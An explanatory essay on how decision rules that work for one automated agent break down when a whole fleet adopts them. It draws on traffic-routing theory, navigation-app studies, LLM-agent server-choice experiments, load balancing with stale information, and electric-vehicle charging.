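# When a goal that suits one machine fails for a fleet

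## What a machine's goal assumes about the world around it

Many automated machines pursue a simple goal in surroundings they share with other machines. Navigation software looks for the quickest road, a car charger waits for cheap electricity, and a trading program buys after a price falls. Engineers usually test such a goal on one machine or a small trial group, while everything around it stays the same. A goal that passes this test can still fail when thousands of machines follow it at once, because together they change the traffic, load or price that made it worthwhile.

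Suppose a car can take either of two roads into the city. The main road takes 40 minutes in the morning, and a side road through a village takes 30 minutes when it is empty. A programmer gives the car the rule "take the side road when the main road is slow", and the car saves ten minutes a day. The whole saving depends on the side road being empty, but a rule for one car doesn't need to include that condition, because one car can't fill a road. This is an environmental assumption, a condition that must hold in the surroundings for a goal or rule to work. Designers tend to leave such assumptions unstated because they always hold for the one machine being designed.

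A fleet is a large number of machines that follow the same or very similar rules in a shared environment, whether one company runs them or several do. The adoption share, written *m*, is the fraction of all agents there that follow the rule. A single-agent test varies one machine's behaviour and holds everyone else's fixed, so it measures how the rule performs at the adoption share at the time of the test, which is usually close to zero.

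### The advantage as a function of the adoption share

Let *g(m)* stand for the advantage of following the rule over not following it when a share *m* of all agents follow it. For the fork, suppose that

*g(m)* = 10 − 40*m* minutes saved.

A single car following the rule gains 10 minutes. The advantage falls to zero when 25% of drivers follow the rule (*m* = 0.25), which is the break-even share. At 50%, each follower loses 10 minutes compared with the drivers who stayed on the main road. A trial on 1% of the traffic would accurately measure a saving of 9.6 minutes, but only for a road with almost no followers.

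The share of traffic following the rule includes other companies' cars. A firm with a tenth of the traffic might expect to save 6 minutes per car. If two rivals of the same size install the same rule, the share rises to 30% and each car following it loses 2 minutes, even though each firm's own share is well below the break-even point.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) plotted the closest earlier version of this function in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He considered choices between two options where a person's payoff depends only on how many others choose each one, and he drew a curve for each option against that number. The vertical gap between the curves is *g*, and they cross at the break-even point. Trouble arises when *g* falls as *m* rises, as it does in the fork. Some of Schelling's pairs of curves behave in the opposite way. Daylight saving time, for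 example, suits each person better once enough others have adopted it. A rule of that sort works better in a large fleet.

Schelling also wrote that whether the count or the proportion matters depends on the situation. For a road, it is mostly the count. If the side road stops being faster at 250 cars, the break-even share is 25% when there are 1,000 cars in total and 12.5% when there are 2,000, provided the main road takes as long as before. As traffic grows, a rule can therefore pass its break-even share even if the percentage of drivers following it stays the same.

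### Lost advantage, losing followers, and harm to everyone

What happens beyond the trial depends on whether followers can drop the rule. If each car compares its journey times and returns to the main road when the side road is no longer faster, the share of followers rises while *g* is positive, falls while it is negative, and settles near 25%, where *g* crosses zero. Schelling described such a crossing as a stable equilibrium if people adjust gradually. Among 1,000 cars, the total saving is largest at half the break-even share, where 125 followers save 5 minutes each, or 625 minutes in all. It falls to zero at 250 followers.

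If the rule is fixed in the software, nothing reduces the share of followers, and once that share passes 25%, they do worse than the drivers who ignore the rule.

The third outcome is that everyone ends up worse off than before, including those who never used the rule. The function *g* cannot show this, because it compares followers with non-followers at the same moment, not with how things stood beforehand. Two versions of the fork with the same *g* illustrate this. In one, the roads are separate, and the main road always takes 40 minutes while the side road takes 30 + 40*m*. In the other, the side road rejoins the main road at a junction where merging cars hold up both streams, so the main road takes 40 + 20*m* and the side road takes 30 + 60*m*.

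| Adoption share | Advantage *g* (min) | Separate roads: side / main (min) | Merging roads: side / main (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 / 40 | 30 / 40 |
| 10% | 6 | 34 / 40 | 36 / 42 |
| 20% | 2 | 38 / 40 | 42 / 44 |
| 25% | 0 | 40 / 40 | 45 / 45 |
| 50% | −10 | 50 / 40 | 60 / 50 |

In the 20% row for merging roads, the rule still beats its alternative by 2 minutes, so it would pass a single-agent test run at that point. Yet every driver on either road takes longer than the 40 minutes everyone took before the rule existed.

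Everyone can be better off even when the rule's advantage disappears. If departing cars relieve the main road, so that it takes 40 − 10*m* minutes while the side road takes 30 + 30*m*, the advantage is again 10 − 40*m*. At 25%, both roads take 37.5 minutes, so the rule no longer gives anyone an edge, but every trip is shorter than the 40 minutes it would take if no one followed the rule.

### The conditions that bring the failure on

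Limited capacity makes *g* fall, and a shared rule pushes *m* up. A shared signal, such as one traffic report that every car reads, makes the followers move at the same moment. When many agents make the same choice at once because they share a signal and a rule, this is called herding. Delay between reading the signal and acting on it leaves agents with stale information, a reading that is out of date by the time they act, so they keep moving after the reason has gone. A fleet can fail without a shared signal or delay. For example, cars that always took the side road would fill it even without a traffic report. But when both are present, the share can swing far past the break-even point before any follower has evidence of it.

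All four were present in an experiment reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). It used groups of sixteen agents, programs that all made their decisions with the same OpenAI large language model. Each agent had one computing job and a choice of two simulated servers, and saw how many requests each server had received, served and rejected in the previous round. In a control test with no breakdowns, server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In all twelve groups, all sixteen agents first chose A, which rejected ten of them. Those ten all switched to B, which had been idle, and eight were rejected again. All eight then went back to A. The groups took four rounds to finish sixteen jobs that the two servers could have processed in two. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected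 agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

The same researchers varied capacity directly. They placed nine agents in front of the two servers with one round left and gave all of them a true record that A, until recently out of service, had just completed a request. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose A. Six jobs finished, and B's two places went unused. With *n* jobs waiting, capacities *a* and *b*, and *h* rounds left, the number of jobs lost when everyone chooses A is

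min{*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)} − min{*n*, *ha*}.

The first term is the number of jobs both servers could finish in time, and the second is the number A could finish alone. For nine jobs and one round, this gives 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with a second round, it gives zero. The agents still chose A unanimously in both cases but lost nothing, because herding does no damage when the chosen server can finish every job in time. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that, in a different setting, whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group depends entirely on the ratio of capacity to population, which a designer can know before release. That is a strong claim to rest on small populations, which were chosen to resemble local deployments of roughly 3 to 15 agents.

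Agents that all follow the same rule fall short of the maximum even when the rule is to choose at random. If each of the nine picks A independently with the same probability, they can average at most 7.40 jobs out of a possible 8, at a probability of about 0.74, because in some rounds chance sends too many to one server. Agents that reason alike usually do worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) summarises earlier research on crowd-avoidance games, which found that similar reasoning correlates agents' actions, so they alternate between overusing and underusing the resource.

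To isolate the effect of a shared signal, Ezaki and colleagues added a number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. The nine agents in a group received either the same number or nine different ones, and each number appeared equally often in both arrangements across the experiment. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose A at almost the same overall rate either way, 160 times out of 216 with common numbers and 158 with different ones. However, average completions were 5.12 jobs with common numbers and 7.25 with different ones, a difference that the rate of choosing A does not reveal. The experiment used simulated servers with a handful of clients, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a real computing service, but the comparison isolates the shared signal as a cause.

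### Bugs, bad measures and the commons

A software bug can be detected in a single machine. A car that misreads its map takes the wrong turn even on an empty road, so an engineer can reproduce the fault on a test track. At the fork, by contrast, every car does what its specification requires, and an engineer who inspects any one of them finds nothing to repair.

The measure of success is not at fault either. If the firm had rewarded its cars for average speed, a car could have scored well by taking a long, fast detour and arriving late. But the firm at the fork wants to save minutes and scores its cars on minutes saved, and that score falls past the break-even share.

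The commons problem is harder to distinguish from this one. In its classic form, herders share a pasture, and each one who adds an animal keeps the gain while the damage spreads over all. A herder can know this and add the animal anyway, since holding back would lose him the gain and prevent little of the damage. In the terms used above, *g* stays positive at every share, but at the fork it doesn't, because past 25% a follower would gain by leaving. The server experiment has the same structure as the fork. With eight others at A, a ninth agent had a six-in-nine chance of being served there and was certain to be served at B. The agents that crowded into A would have done better at B, yet Haiku agents kept crowding into A in every case when the researchers told them how many competitors remained.

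Schelling would not have given the distinction much weight. He treated two pastures and two highways as a single problem, and wrote that whether the curves cross "hardly seems crucial", because in either case the best total requires some people to choose differently than they would on their own. The merging roads partly support him. Between a share of about 17% and one of 25%, each follower still gains by following while everyone is later than before, which is a commons problem. Beyond 25%, the followers also hurt themselves by following. The difference matters to a designer because better information might persuade a follower who loses by the rule to stop, but it gives a follower who gains from the rule no reason to stop.

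### Merton and the forecast that changes its object

The idea that acting on a description of the world can change that world is much older than automated fleets. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which makes the account come true. He wrote that public predictions "become an integral part of the situation". Withdrawing at the first rumour is a prudent rule for a single depositor, but it rests on the environmental assumption that the bank can still pay, which becomes false when every depositor follows the rule.

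Merton thought a change in institutions, rather than in the depositors' nature, had removed the grounds for a bank run. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the years around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the United States introduced federal deposit insurance and other banking laws. The decades were too different to attribute the whole drop to deposit insurance, but the drop fits Merton's view.

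The crowded side road is the reverse case, a self-defeating forecast. The report "the side road is clear" becomes false because drivers act on it. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and mentioned it only in a 1948 footnote, where he said it was important but that he would not consider it. He referred readers to his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" for a general statement. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among later rediscoveries or renamings of Merton's other concept, the self-fulfilling prophecy.

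The Victorian logician John Venn, in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, had already explained why self-defeating predictions are awkward for any science of behaviour. Publishing the Nautical Almanac has no effect on the planets, he observed, but publishing a prediction of what people will do gives them a new motive. In his example, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the people repent, and the city survives. Had Jonah foretold the repentance instead, it might never have happened. Venn concluded that an observer can foresee the reaction and still be unable to announce a flat prediction without making it false. That holds for a forecast such as "the side road will be clear", but less so for one that gives a quantity. With separate roads, a forecast of 40 minutes on both would prove correct if a quarter of the drivers responded to it by taking the side road. Economists and machine-learning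 researchers later developed a formal theory of when such a forecast exists and whether repeated correction finds it.

Merton held that the effect is "peculiar to human affairs". Like Venn, he drew his contrast from astronomy, noting that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Machines that act on forecasts fit neither category, because they are not human but, unlike a comet, can receive a prediction and respond to it. A car that receives a traffic report and turns off the main road lengthens the queue in the village, whether or not anyone is inside the car.

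## Taking the faster road: navigation apps

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and TomTom mostly recommend the route that is fastest now. This relies on the route staying fast while the driver is on it, even if everyone else who sees the same map chooses it too. In *The power of collaboration*, Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026) wrote that the top navigation products all route each vehicle individually and that none yet optimises traffic across a whole network.

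### User equilibrium and the price of anarchy

The balance at the fork, with 25% of drivers on the side road, is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by changing route alone. All the routes in use take the same time, and any unused route would take at least as long. The mathematician John Wardrop described this pattern in 1952 and contrasted it with the system optimum, in which the average journey takes as little time as possible. The two usually differ because drivers choose roads to save themselves time and ignore the delay they add for others. A company that owns many cars bears some of that delay itself, so it may hold congestion down, as Boffa, Ceesay and Iozzi (2026) note in *Congestion and the market structure of fleets*.

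The economist Arthur Pigou had described the problem in 1920 with two roads. In a modern version, a wide road always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one takes 60*m* minutes, where *m* is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it, *m* reaches 1, and every trip lasts 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly instead, half of them take 30 minutes and half take 60, an average of 45. No other split does better, because the average is

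60*m* × *m* + 60(1 − *m*) = 60(1 − *m* + *m*²),

which is lowest at *m* = 0.5. Nobody loses by the even split, since the drivers on the wide road take the same 60 minutes as before. But it doesn't last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the wide road can save almost 30 minutes by switching.

The price of anarchy is the average travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the lowest average possible. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio can't exceed 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic. On real roads, travel time rises much more steeply near capacity, so the limit doesn't apply.

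### Braess's example

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every journey longer. In the textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow stretch carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

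Then the authorities open a free link, so short that it takes no time, from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one. The first driver to use it covers both narrow stretches in 40 minutes and saves 25. If a share *m* of drivers use the link and the rest still split evenly, each narrow stretch carries 2,000(1 + *m*) cars. A trip over the link then takes 40(1 + *m*) minutes, and a trip by either old route takes 65 + 20*m*. The advantage of the link is

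*g*(*m*) = 25 − 20*m*,

which is still 5 minutes when everyone uses it. All 4,000 drivers therefore end up on both narrow stretches and take 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 85.

The link lengthens the average trip only when more than 25% of drivers use it. Averaged over all drivers, a trip takes 65 − 5*m* + 20*m*² minutes, where *m* is the share of drivers using the link. This average falls slightly, from 65 minutes to 64.7, when 12.5% use the link, and is back at 65 when 25% do. In a trial with a tenth of the traffic, each driver on the link would save 23 minutes compared with the old routes, and the average trip across all drivers would be slightly shorter.

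An app can have the same effect without any construction, by showing drivers a link they didn't know about. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) describes earlier work on this "informational Braess' paradox", in which telling drivers about more routes can increase total travel time. In that work, traffic was least efficient when every driver had complete information.

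### When more app users lengthen the average trip

Toso and colleagues also built their own model, in which the share of app users can vary. An access road leads to two routes. The short one is 0.875 km long, has one lane and can carry 900 cars an hour. The long one is 1.35 km and can carry 1,800. Drivers without the app choose by habit, and 33% of them take the short route whatever the traffic. App users respond to current travel times, and compliance measures how strongly they respond. At high compliance nearly all of them take the faster route even if it is only slightly faster, while at low compliance they divide between the routes almost as drivers without the app do.

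With the model's parameters, travel time is 1.05 + *f*/150 minutes on the short route and 1.62 + *f*/150 minutes on the long one, where *f* is the number of cars per hour on that route. If 1,500 cars arrive each hour and none has the app, the short route takes 4.4 minutes, the long one 8.3, and the average trip 7.0. As the share of app users grows, with high compliance, they all take the short route until, at a share of 29.6%, both routes take 6.3 minutes. Above that share, the average stays the same because additional app users divide between the routes and keep the times equal.

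The average trip is shortest at a slightly lower share, 27.5%, because app users don't count the delay they cause other drivers. They compare each route's driving time on an empty road plus *f*/150. To minimise the average, they would have to include that delay, which doubles the second term to 2*f*/150. The optimum has 771 cars an hour on the short route, while the user equilibrium has 793. Toso and colleagues prove that, with high compliance, adoption beyond the best share lengthens the average trip whenever the route that is faster under drivers' habitual choices is also faster when empty.

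In this example, though, the average trip lengthens by about 0.2 seconds. With full adoption, it is still 40 seconds shorter than without the app. The average trip is about 11% slower than the optimum under the habitual split and less than 0.1% slower at the equilibrium.

The result is much worse when 2,100 cars arrive each hour. Without the app, 693 of them take the short route and 1,407 take the long one, and both routes can carry their traffic. With high compliance, once about 15% of drivers use the app, more than 900 cars an hour head for the short route. The excess waits on the access road, where the queue grows without limit, even though the two routes together could carry 2,700 cars an hour. The app in the model doesn't correct this because it counts only the time on each route, not the queue at the entrance. With low compliance, the queue forms only when nearly everyone has the app.

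A real app would probably detect such a queue, so the endless growth is an artifact of the model. Toso and colleagues also ran the heavier case in Aimsun, commercial software that simulates individual vehicles. The short route again filled up at high shares, but the density of cars on the access road levelled off. Total travel time on the two routes fell because fewer cars got onto them, so measuring only those routes would have made the blockage look like an improvement.

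In a model of a larger network, the faster roads lost their advantage at a similarly low share of app use. Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, modelled the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel main streets that drivers use as detours, with 27,500 vehicles an hour. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway and the detours were quicker. At about 17% app use, all three routes took the same time.

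### Three simulated cities

In a city, journeys also cross each other. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with SUMO, an open-source program that moves each vehicle through junctions, queues and traffic lights. They estimated trip demand from GPS records and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services. They then raised the share of cars following one service from zero to 100% in steps of ten points, and ran each step ten times with different randomly chosen cars. For the other cars, they multiplied each road's expected travel time by a random factor between 1 and 5 to imitate imperfect knowledge, and the simulator then chose the fastest route.

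They measured route diversity by counting the road segments that at least one car used. Diversity rose by about 1% at most until between a quarter and half of the cars followed the service, and then it fell. When every car followed the service in heavy traffic, diversity was lower than without the service by 12–14% in Florence, 10–14% in Rome and 4–7% in Milan. The services directed cars to highways and main arteries, which make up about 6% of the road network. In Florence, those roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36%.

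Concentrating traffic on fewer roads does harm only where the favoured routes meet. When Cornacchia and colleagues sent every car on an artificial grid from the same start to the same destination, route diversity and emissions both fell as adoption rose. Emissions levelled off only when the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first in the middle of the grid.

That may explain why the three cities differed. In light traffic, most services cut emissions steadily as adoption rose. In heavy traffic, the saving in Florence was largest at 70–80% adoption and then shrank. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% when every car followed them, while Mapbox cut them most at 60% adoption and Bing Maps at 70%. In Rome, the adoption rate that gave the lowest emissions ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's eco-routing. As adoption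 rose further, four of the six services raised emissions above the level without them, Bing Maps by 9.1%. The services had moved traffic onto main roads with spare capacity in Milan, but onto roads that were already busy in Rome. Even TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs fuel consumption against travel time for each car, followed the same pattern as the others.

Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the simulated services relied on typical conditions and recommended the same routes however many cars followed them. The researchers expect feedback between apps and drivers to make concentration worse, and think their figures are probably too low. The figures could also be too high, because an app with live data would steer some cars away from a road that had filled up.

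These findings seem to contradict the I-210 model, in which apps moved traffic off the main road. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) likewise describes apps as spreading congestion through the network. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what drivers do without an app. Keimer and colleagues had them stay on the freeway, so an app could only disperse them. Cornacchia and colleagues used random errors to scatter them across routes, so an app tended to gather them. Neither baseline measures how people drove before apps existed.

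### What researchers have measured on real streets

The largest street experiment so far altered Google Maps. Over six months in ten US cities, Arora, Kreidieh and their collaborators switched on different days between the app's usual routing and a version that treated about 100 congested road segments in each city as slower than they were, so that the app preferred alternatives with similar travel times. The app recommended a different route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that took the diverted cars. At the busiest times, the gain across all affected segments was about 0.5%.

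Speeds on the chosen segments rose most in Los Angeles, by about 4.6%, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the study. The alternative routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones. The report quotes Michael Manville, an urban planner at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had no part in the study. He said it confirmed an old view among traffic engineers that diverting a few cars makes a noticeable difference when a main road is close to saturation.

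The experiment is direct evidence that the usual rule puts too many cars on the busiest roads. If the ordinary recommendations had already been optimal for the whole system, diverting 2% of trips would have slowed traffic overall. The experiment is also evidence that the loss is modest, or at least the part of it that such a small change can recover. A company ran the test on its own product, though it worked with university researchers and the results appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The test compared two kinds of app routing, so it can't show whether traffic would be better or worse without apps.

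The gain also depends on the number of cars staying the same. Faster roads attract more driving, an effect transport engineers call induced demand. Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley engineer and co-author of the study, told reporters that the team kept the changes small partly for this reason.

Most evidence of harm in particular neighbourhoods comes from reports rather than measurements. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes minor roads that deteriorated under traffic they weren't built for, and mayors who wanted the apps to suggest only main roads. A route through a village can save each driver a minute but leave residents worse off, and average travel time doesn't measure that harm.

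The same problem can arise on a smaller scale when cars choose lanes. An automated car moving to the faster lane relies on the gap it detected still being there, and that gap may fit only one car. If several cars behind it use the same rule, they may all head for the gap, and the lane slows down when those behind have to brake. The Google experiment and the simulations by Toso, Cornacchia and their colleagues covered road choice, so they don't measure how large this effect is among automated cars.

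### Do apps still beat driving without them?

A defender of the apps could object that the system optimum is the wrong standard, since drivers without an app don't reach it either. They follow habit and sit in queues they could have avoided. Apps bring them closer to user equilibrium, which may be much better than what they did before, as it is in Toso and colleagues' lighter-traffic case.

Google's earlier research supports this. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Users whose route the app changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%. But these figures only cover the app's users, so the effect on traffic as a whole may differ, and the simulation used conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic.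 The researchers expected larger emission savings once congestion returned. The results from Rome suggest that heavier traffic can have the opposite effect if enough drivers use the app.

The objection also depends on traffic settling at an equilibrium. Po, Yeung and Saad (2020), in *The Futility of Being Selfish*, tested this with simulated drivers who began on the shortest path to a shared destination. In each round, a fixed share of them switched to the route that would have been best in the round before. In an example with 14 cars, traffic settled by the ninth round when half of them could switch at a time. When all of them switched together, they acted on the same outdated information, crowding onto the roads that had just been empty, then back again, and never settled. In dense traffic, settling became much rarer once more than a tenth of drivers switched at once. Real drivers set out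 at different times and receive updates on the way, which should reduce these swings.

Po and colleagues also measured a single round of switching and found that the total cost of travel fell when a small share of drivers switched but rose above its starting level when a large share did. Switchers gained only while they were few, but drivers who kept their original route gained however many switched. Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, simulated drivers re-routing during their trips and found that traffic improved when 30–60% of drivers did so.

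The models that vary the share of app users up to 100% give different answers:

| Setting | Share with the best result | At high adoption, compared with no app |
|---|---|---|
| Toso and colleagues, 1,500 cars an hour, high compliance | 27.5% | Average trip about 10% shorter |
| Toso and colleagues, 2,100 cars an hour, high compliance | Below about 15% | Cars queue at the entrance |
| Cornacchia and colleagues, Florence, heavy traffic | 70–80% | Emissions lower, but the saving has shrunk |
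| Cornacchia and colleagues, Milan, heavy traffic | 60–100%, depending on the service | Emissions 19–22% lower with Google Maps and TomTom |
| Cornacchia and colleagues, Rome, heavy traffic | 20–70%, depending on the service | Emissions 0.5–9.1% higher with four of the six services |

Below about 15% adoption, the objection holds in all of these settings. Most studies from the 1990s also found a large benefit for informed drivers while they were few, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). From 15% to about 60%, whether the objection holds depends on how much room is left on the roads that the apps favour. Cornacchia and colleagues write that for most services the environmental benefit vanishes beyond 60–80%, but in their own figures for Milan, four of the six services still produced large savings at 100%. The objection can therefore hold even at full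 adoption, but it fails for most services in Rome and, in heavy traffic, on the two routes studied by Toso and colleagues.

It is hard to place a real city on this scale. Google Maps has more than two billion users a month, but we can't tell from that number what share of the cars on a given road at rush hour are following an app. Counting one company's users would also understate that share. Cornacchia and colleagues found that routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average, so a driver who switches to a rival app often ends up on the same roads.

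Better data may come from California, where the legislature has passed a bill, AB 2015, that would require the state's transport agency to study how navigation apps affect highways and local roads. In September 2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. The agency's findings would be due by 1 January 2028, according to unwire.hk.

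## Using the idle charger and the cheap hour: electric vehicles

Software can use simple rules to choose where and when to charge an electric car. One rule is to drive to the station that a map shows with the most free plugs, and another is to charge at home when electricity is cheapest. Each works if few other cars respond to the same map or price. When many do, drivers at the station have to queue, but those charging at home usually notice nothing.

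### Herding on a charger map

Suppose ten cars need to charge, and a map that refreshes every five minutes shows three stations with 4, 3 and 3 free plugs. If each car drives to the station with the most free plugs, all ten go to the first. Four plug in and six queue, while six plugs at the other stations stand idle. If the six waiting cars check the map again and all go to the second station, three of them have to queue there too, much like the AI agents that switched back and forth between two servers.

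There was a plug for every car, and the map was accurate when the cars read it. But if each car had ignored the map and picked one of the three stations at random, an average of 1.8 cars would have had to queue instead of six.

Computer scientists studied this problem long before charging maps existed, because computing jobs also have to be divided among servers. Brooker (2012) notes that constantly sharing exact server loads takes a lot of resources, which makes it attractive to work from a saved copy. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models what happens when that copy is out of date. Each server finishes an average of one job per unit of time, and jobs arrive at an average rate of λ per server. A bulletin board lists the length of every queue but updates only every *T* units of time. Each arriving job goes to a random server, to the server with the shortest listed queue,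 or to the one with the shortest listed queue among two or three chosen at random.

The danger of the shortest-queue rule is clear from the rate at which jobs reach the servers that appear idle. Let *b* be the fraction of servers that the board shows as idle. If every job goes to one of them, each receives jobs at a rate of

λ/*b*.

With λ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, that is nine jobs per unit of time at a server that can finish one. The flood continues until the next update, while the other servers empty. If each job instead compares two randomly picked servers, the chance that at least one of them appears idle is 1 − (1 − *b*)², so each server that appears idle receives jobs at a rate of

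λ(1 − (1 − *b*)²)/*b* = λ(2 − *b*).

With the same numbers, this comes to 1.71. It can never exceed 2λ, no matter how few servers appear idle. The queue there still grows, but slowly, and the other servers keep receiving work.

Mitzenmacher simulated 100 servers at 50% and 90% of their capacity. Choosing the shortest queue worked best when the information about queue lengths was always current. When that information was even slightly old, choosing the shortest queue did worse than choosing at random, especially under heavy load. He called this herd behaviour and compared it to a supermarket announcing that "Aisle 7 is now open", after which Aisle 7 often becomes the longest queue. Picking two servers at random and choosing the shorter queue was the best of these rules over a wide range of update intervals, and for much of that range it was substantially better than choosing the shortest of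 three. When the information was very old, choosing at random was best.

Comparing two options also works well when the information is current. In *The Power of Two Random Choices*, Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman survey the simplest case, in which *n* jobs arrive one after another at *n* servers and none of them finishes. If each job picks a server at random, the fullest server ends up with about log *n*/log log *n* jobs. If each job takes the emptier of two random servers, the figure drops to about log log *n*/log 2, plus a constant. It drops because a job can join a server that already has, for example, three jobs only if both of its picks have at least three. If a quarter of the servers do, the chance of that is one in sixteen. At the next level it is roughly one in 256, so long queues are very rare. Adding a third option helps much less than adding the second.

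In the three-station example, comparing two random stations leaves an average of 2.9 cars queuing. That is less than half as many as when every car picks the apparent best station, but more than when cars choose at random, because all ten cars act on the same reading of the map and two of the three possible pairs include the first station. The method helps more in a large network of stations when the map is reasonably up to date.

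### How old a charger map is when the car arrives

Choosing the shortest queue works very well in Mitzenmacher's model if only a few jobs arrive between updates. *Improving Operational Efficiency In EV Ridepooling Fleets* (Provoost, Kamilaris and colleagues, 2022) reports that a daytime charging session lasts about 30 minutes, so few plugs pass from one vehicle to another in five minutes. A five-minute refresh might therefore seem harmless.

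But the car still has to drive to the station. If the drive takes 20 minutes, even information from a live map is two-thirds of a charging session old when the car arrives. Mitzenmacher also modelled this kind of delay, with jobs that always acted on information from *T* units of time earlier, and the results were very similar. Refreshing the map every second would therefore help little, because the information goes stale mainly during the drive.

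A forecast doesn't necessarily help either. If every car receives the same one, they all drive to the same station. *An approximate analysis of load balancing using stale state information* finds the same problem with sending each customer to the queue expected to be shortest when the underlying data are old.

Counting the cars already on their way works better. Mitzenmacher tested a board that added each job to a server's listed queue as soon as the job chose that server, but recorded finished jobs only at the next update. With many servers and long gaps between updates, this did substantially better than comparing two random servers. A charging map could do the same with reservations, removing a plug from the count when a car sets off for it. All ten cars in the example would then find a plug. This works only if the cars share one reservation system. A map that counts only its own users'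 cars would still show a plug as free when a rival app's user is heading for it.

### What studies of charging stations have found

Several studies model crowded charging stations, but direct measurements of herding on a charger map are hard to find.

*Optimal EV Charging Decisions Considering Charging Rate Characteristics and Congestion Effects* (2023) compares a model in which each car's waiting time is fixed with one in which it depends on other drivers' choices. It finds that two cars in the same place can have opposite best choices if their batteries hold different amounts of charge. Software that accounts for each battery's charge would therefore keep some cars from making the same choice as the others, even without a reservation system.

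The rule drivers follow for when to recharge can also cause congestion. *Phase separation induces congestion waves in electric vehicle charging* (2022) describes waves of congestion that appear around the point where stations are fully used but not yet overloaded. An operator that wants neither idle plugs nor queues would aim for roughly that point. The study suggests that drivers wait until their batteries are lower before recharging, which would limit the congestion to a small range of vehicle densities. More reliable range estimates, or software that decides when to charge, could lead them to wait.

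Provoost and colleagues write that drivers in most electric taxi services make "egoistic" charging decisions, often without knowing what other vehicles are doing. Using data from New York City, they simulated a fleet in which a central system predicts when each vehicle will be idle and assigns it a charging station. Peak electricity demand was 17.39% lower than with the best alternative they tested. The system also beat every alternative by at least 5% on a score designed to reflect profit, a gain worth about $70,000 a week for 6,000 vehicles.

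Ma, Connors and Viti (2024), in *Congestion-Aware Charging Coordination for Electric Ride-Hailing Fleets under Stochastic Demand*, tested a reservation system on 100 simulated vehicles in an area resembling Manhattan. With 4,000 customers a day, the system raised profit by up to 21.68% and the share of customers served by up to 22.22%, compared with the weakest policy they tested.

Neither result isolates the harm from herding. Provoost and colleagues' system also predicts idle time, and Ma and colleagues' system plans charging a day ahead around electricity prices, so some of the gains may come from better planning for each vehicle. Both systems are also designed for a single operator that can direct every car, which the publisher of a public charging map cannot do.

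### The cheap hour and the neighbourhood transformer

Under time-of-use pricing, electricity costs more in the hours when demand is usually high and less in the others. *Smooth Operator?* (Rapson and Shaffer, 2025) reports that the number of US customers on some form of time-varying rate grew from 4.6 million in 2013 to 15.6 million in 2023. Electric cars suit such rates unusually well because they often stay parked for much longer than they need to charge, and their software can start charging at a set time.

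For a single car, charging in the cheap hours saves money and relieves the grid. This depends on the local equipment having spare capacity at that time, which it does as long as the neighbours' chargers are off. The equipment most at risk is the transformer at the end of the line, which often serves only five to ten homes. A household without an electric car typically draws 0.5 to 5 kW over a day, while a common home charger draws about 7 kW. A few chargers running together can exceed the transformer's rated capacity even when the wider grid has power to spare. This overload wears out equipment on one street, whereas many devices switching off together can disturb an entire grid.

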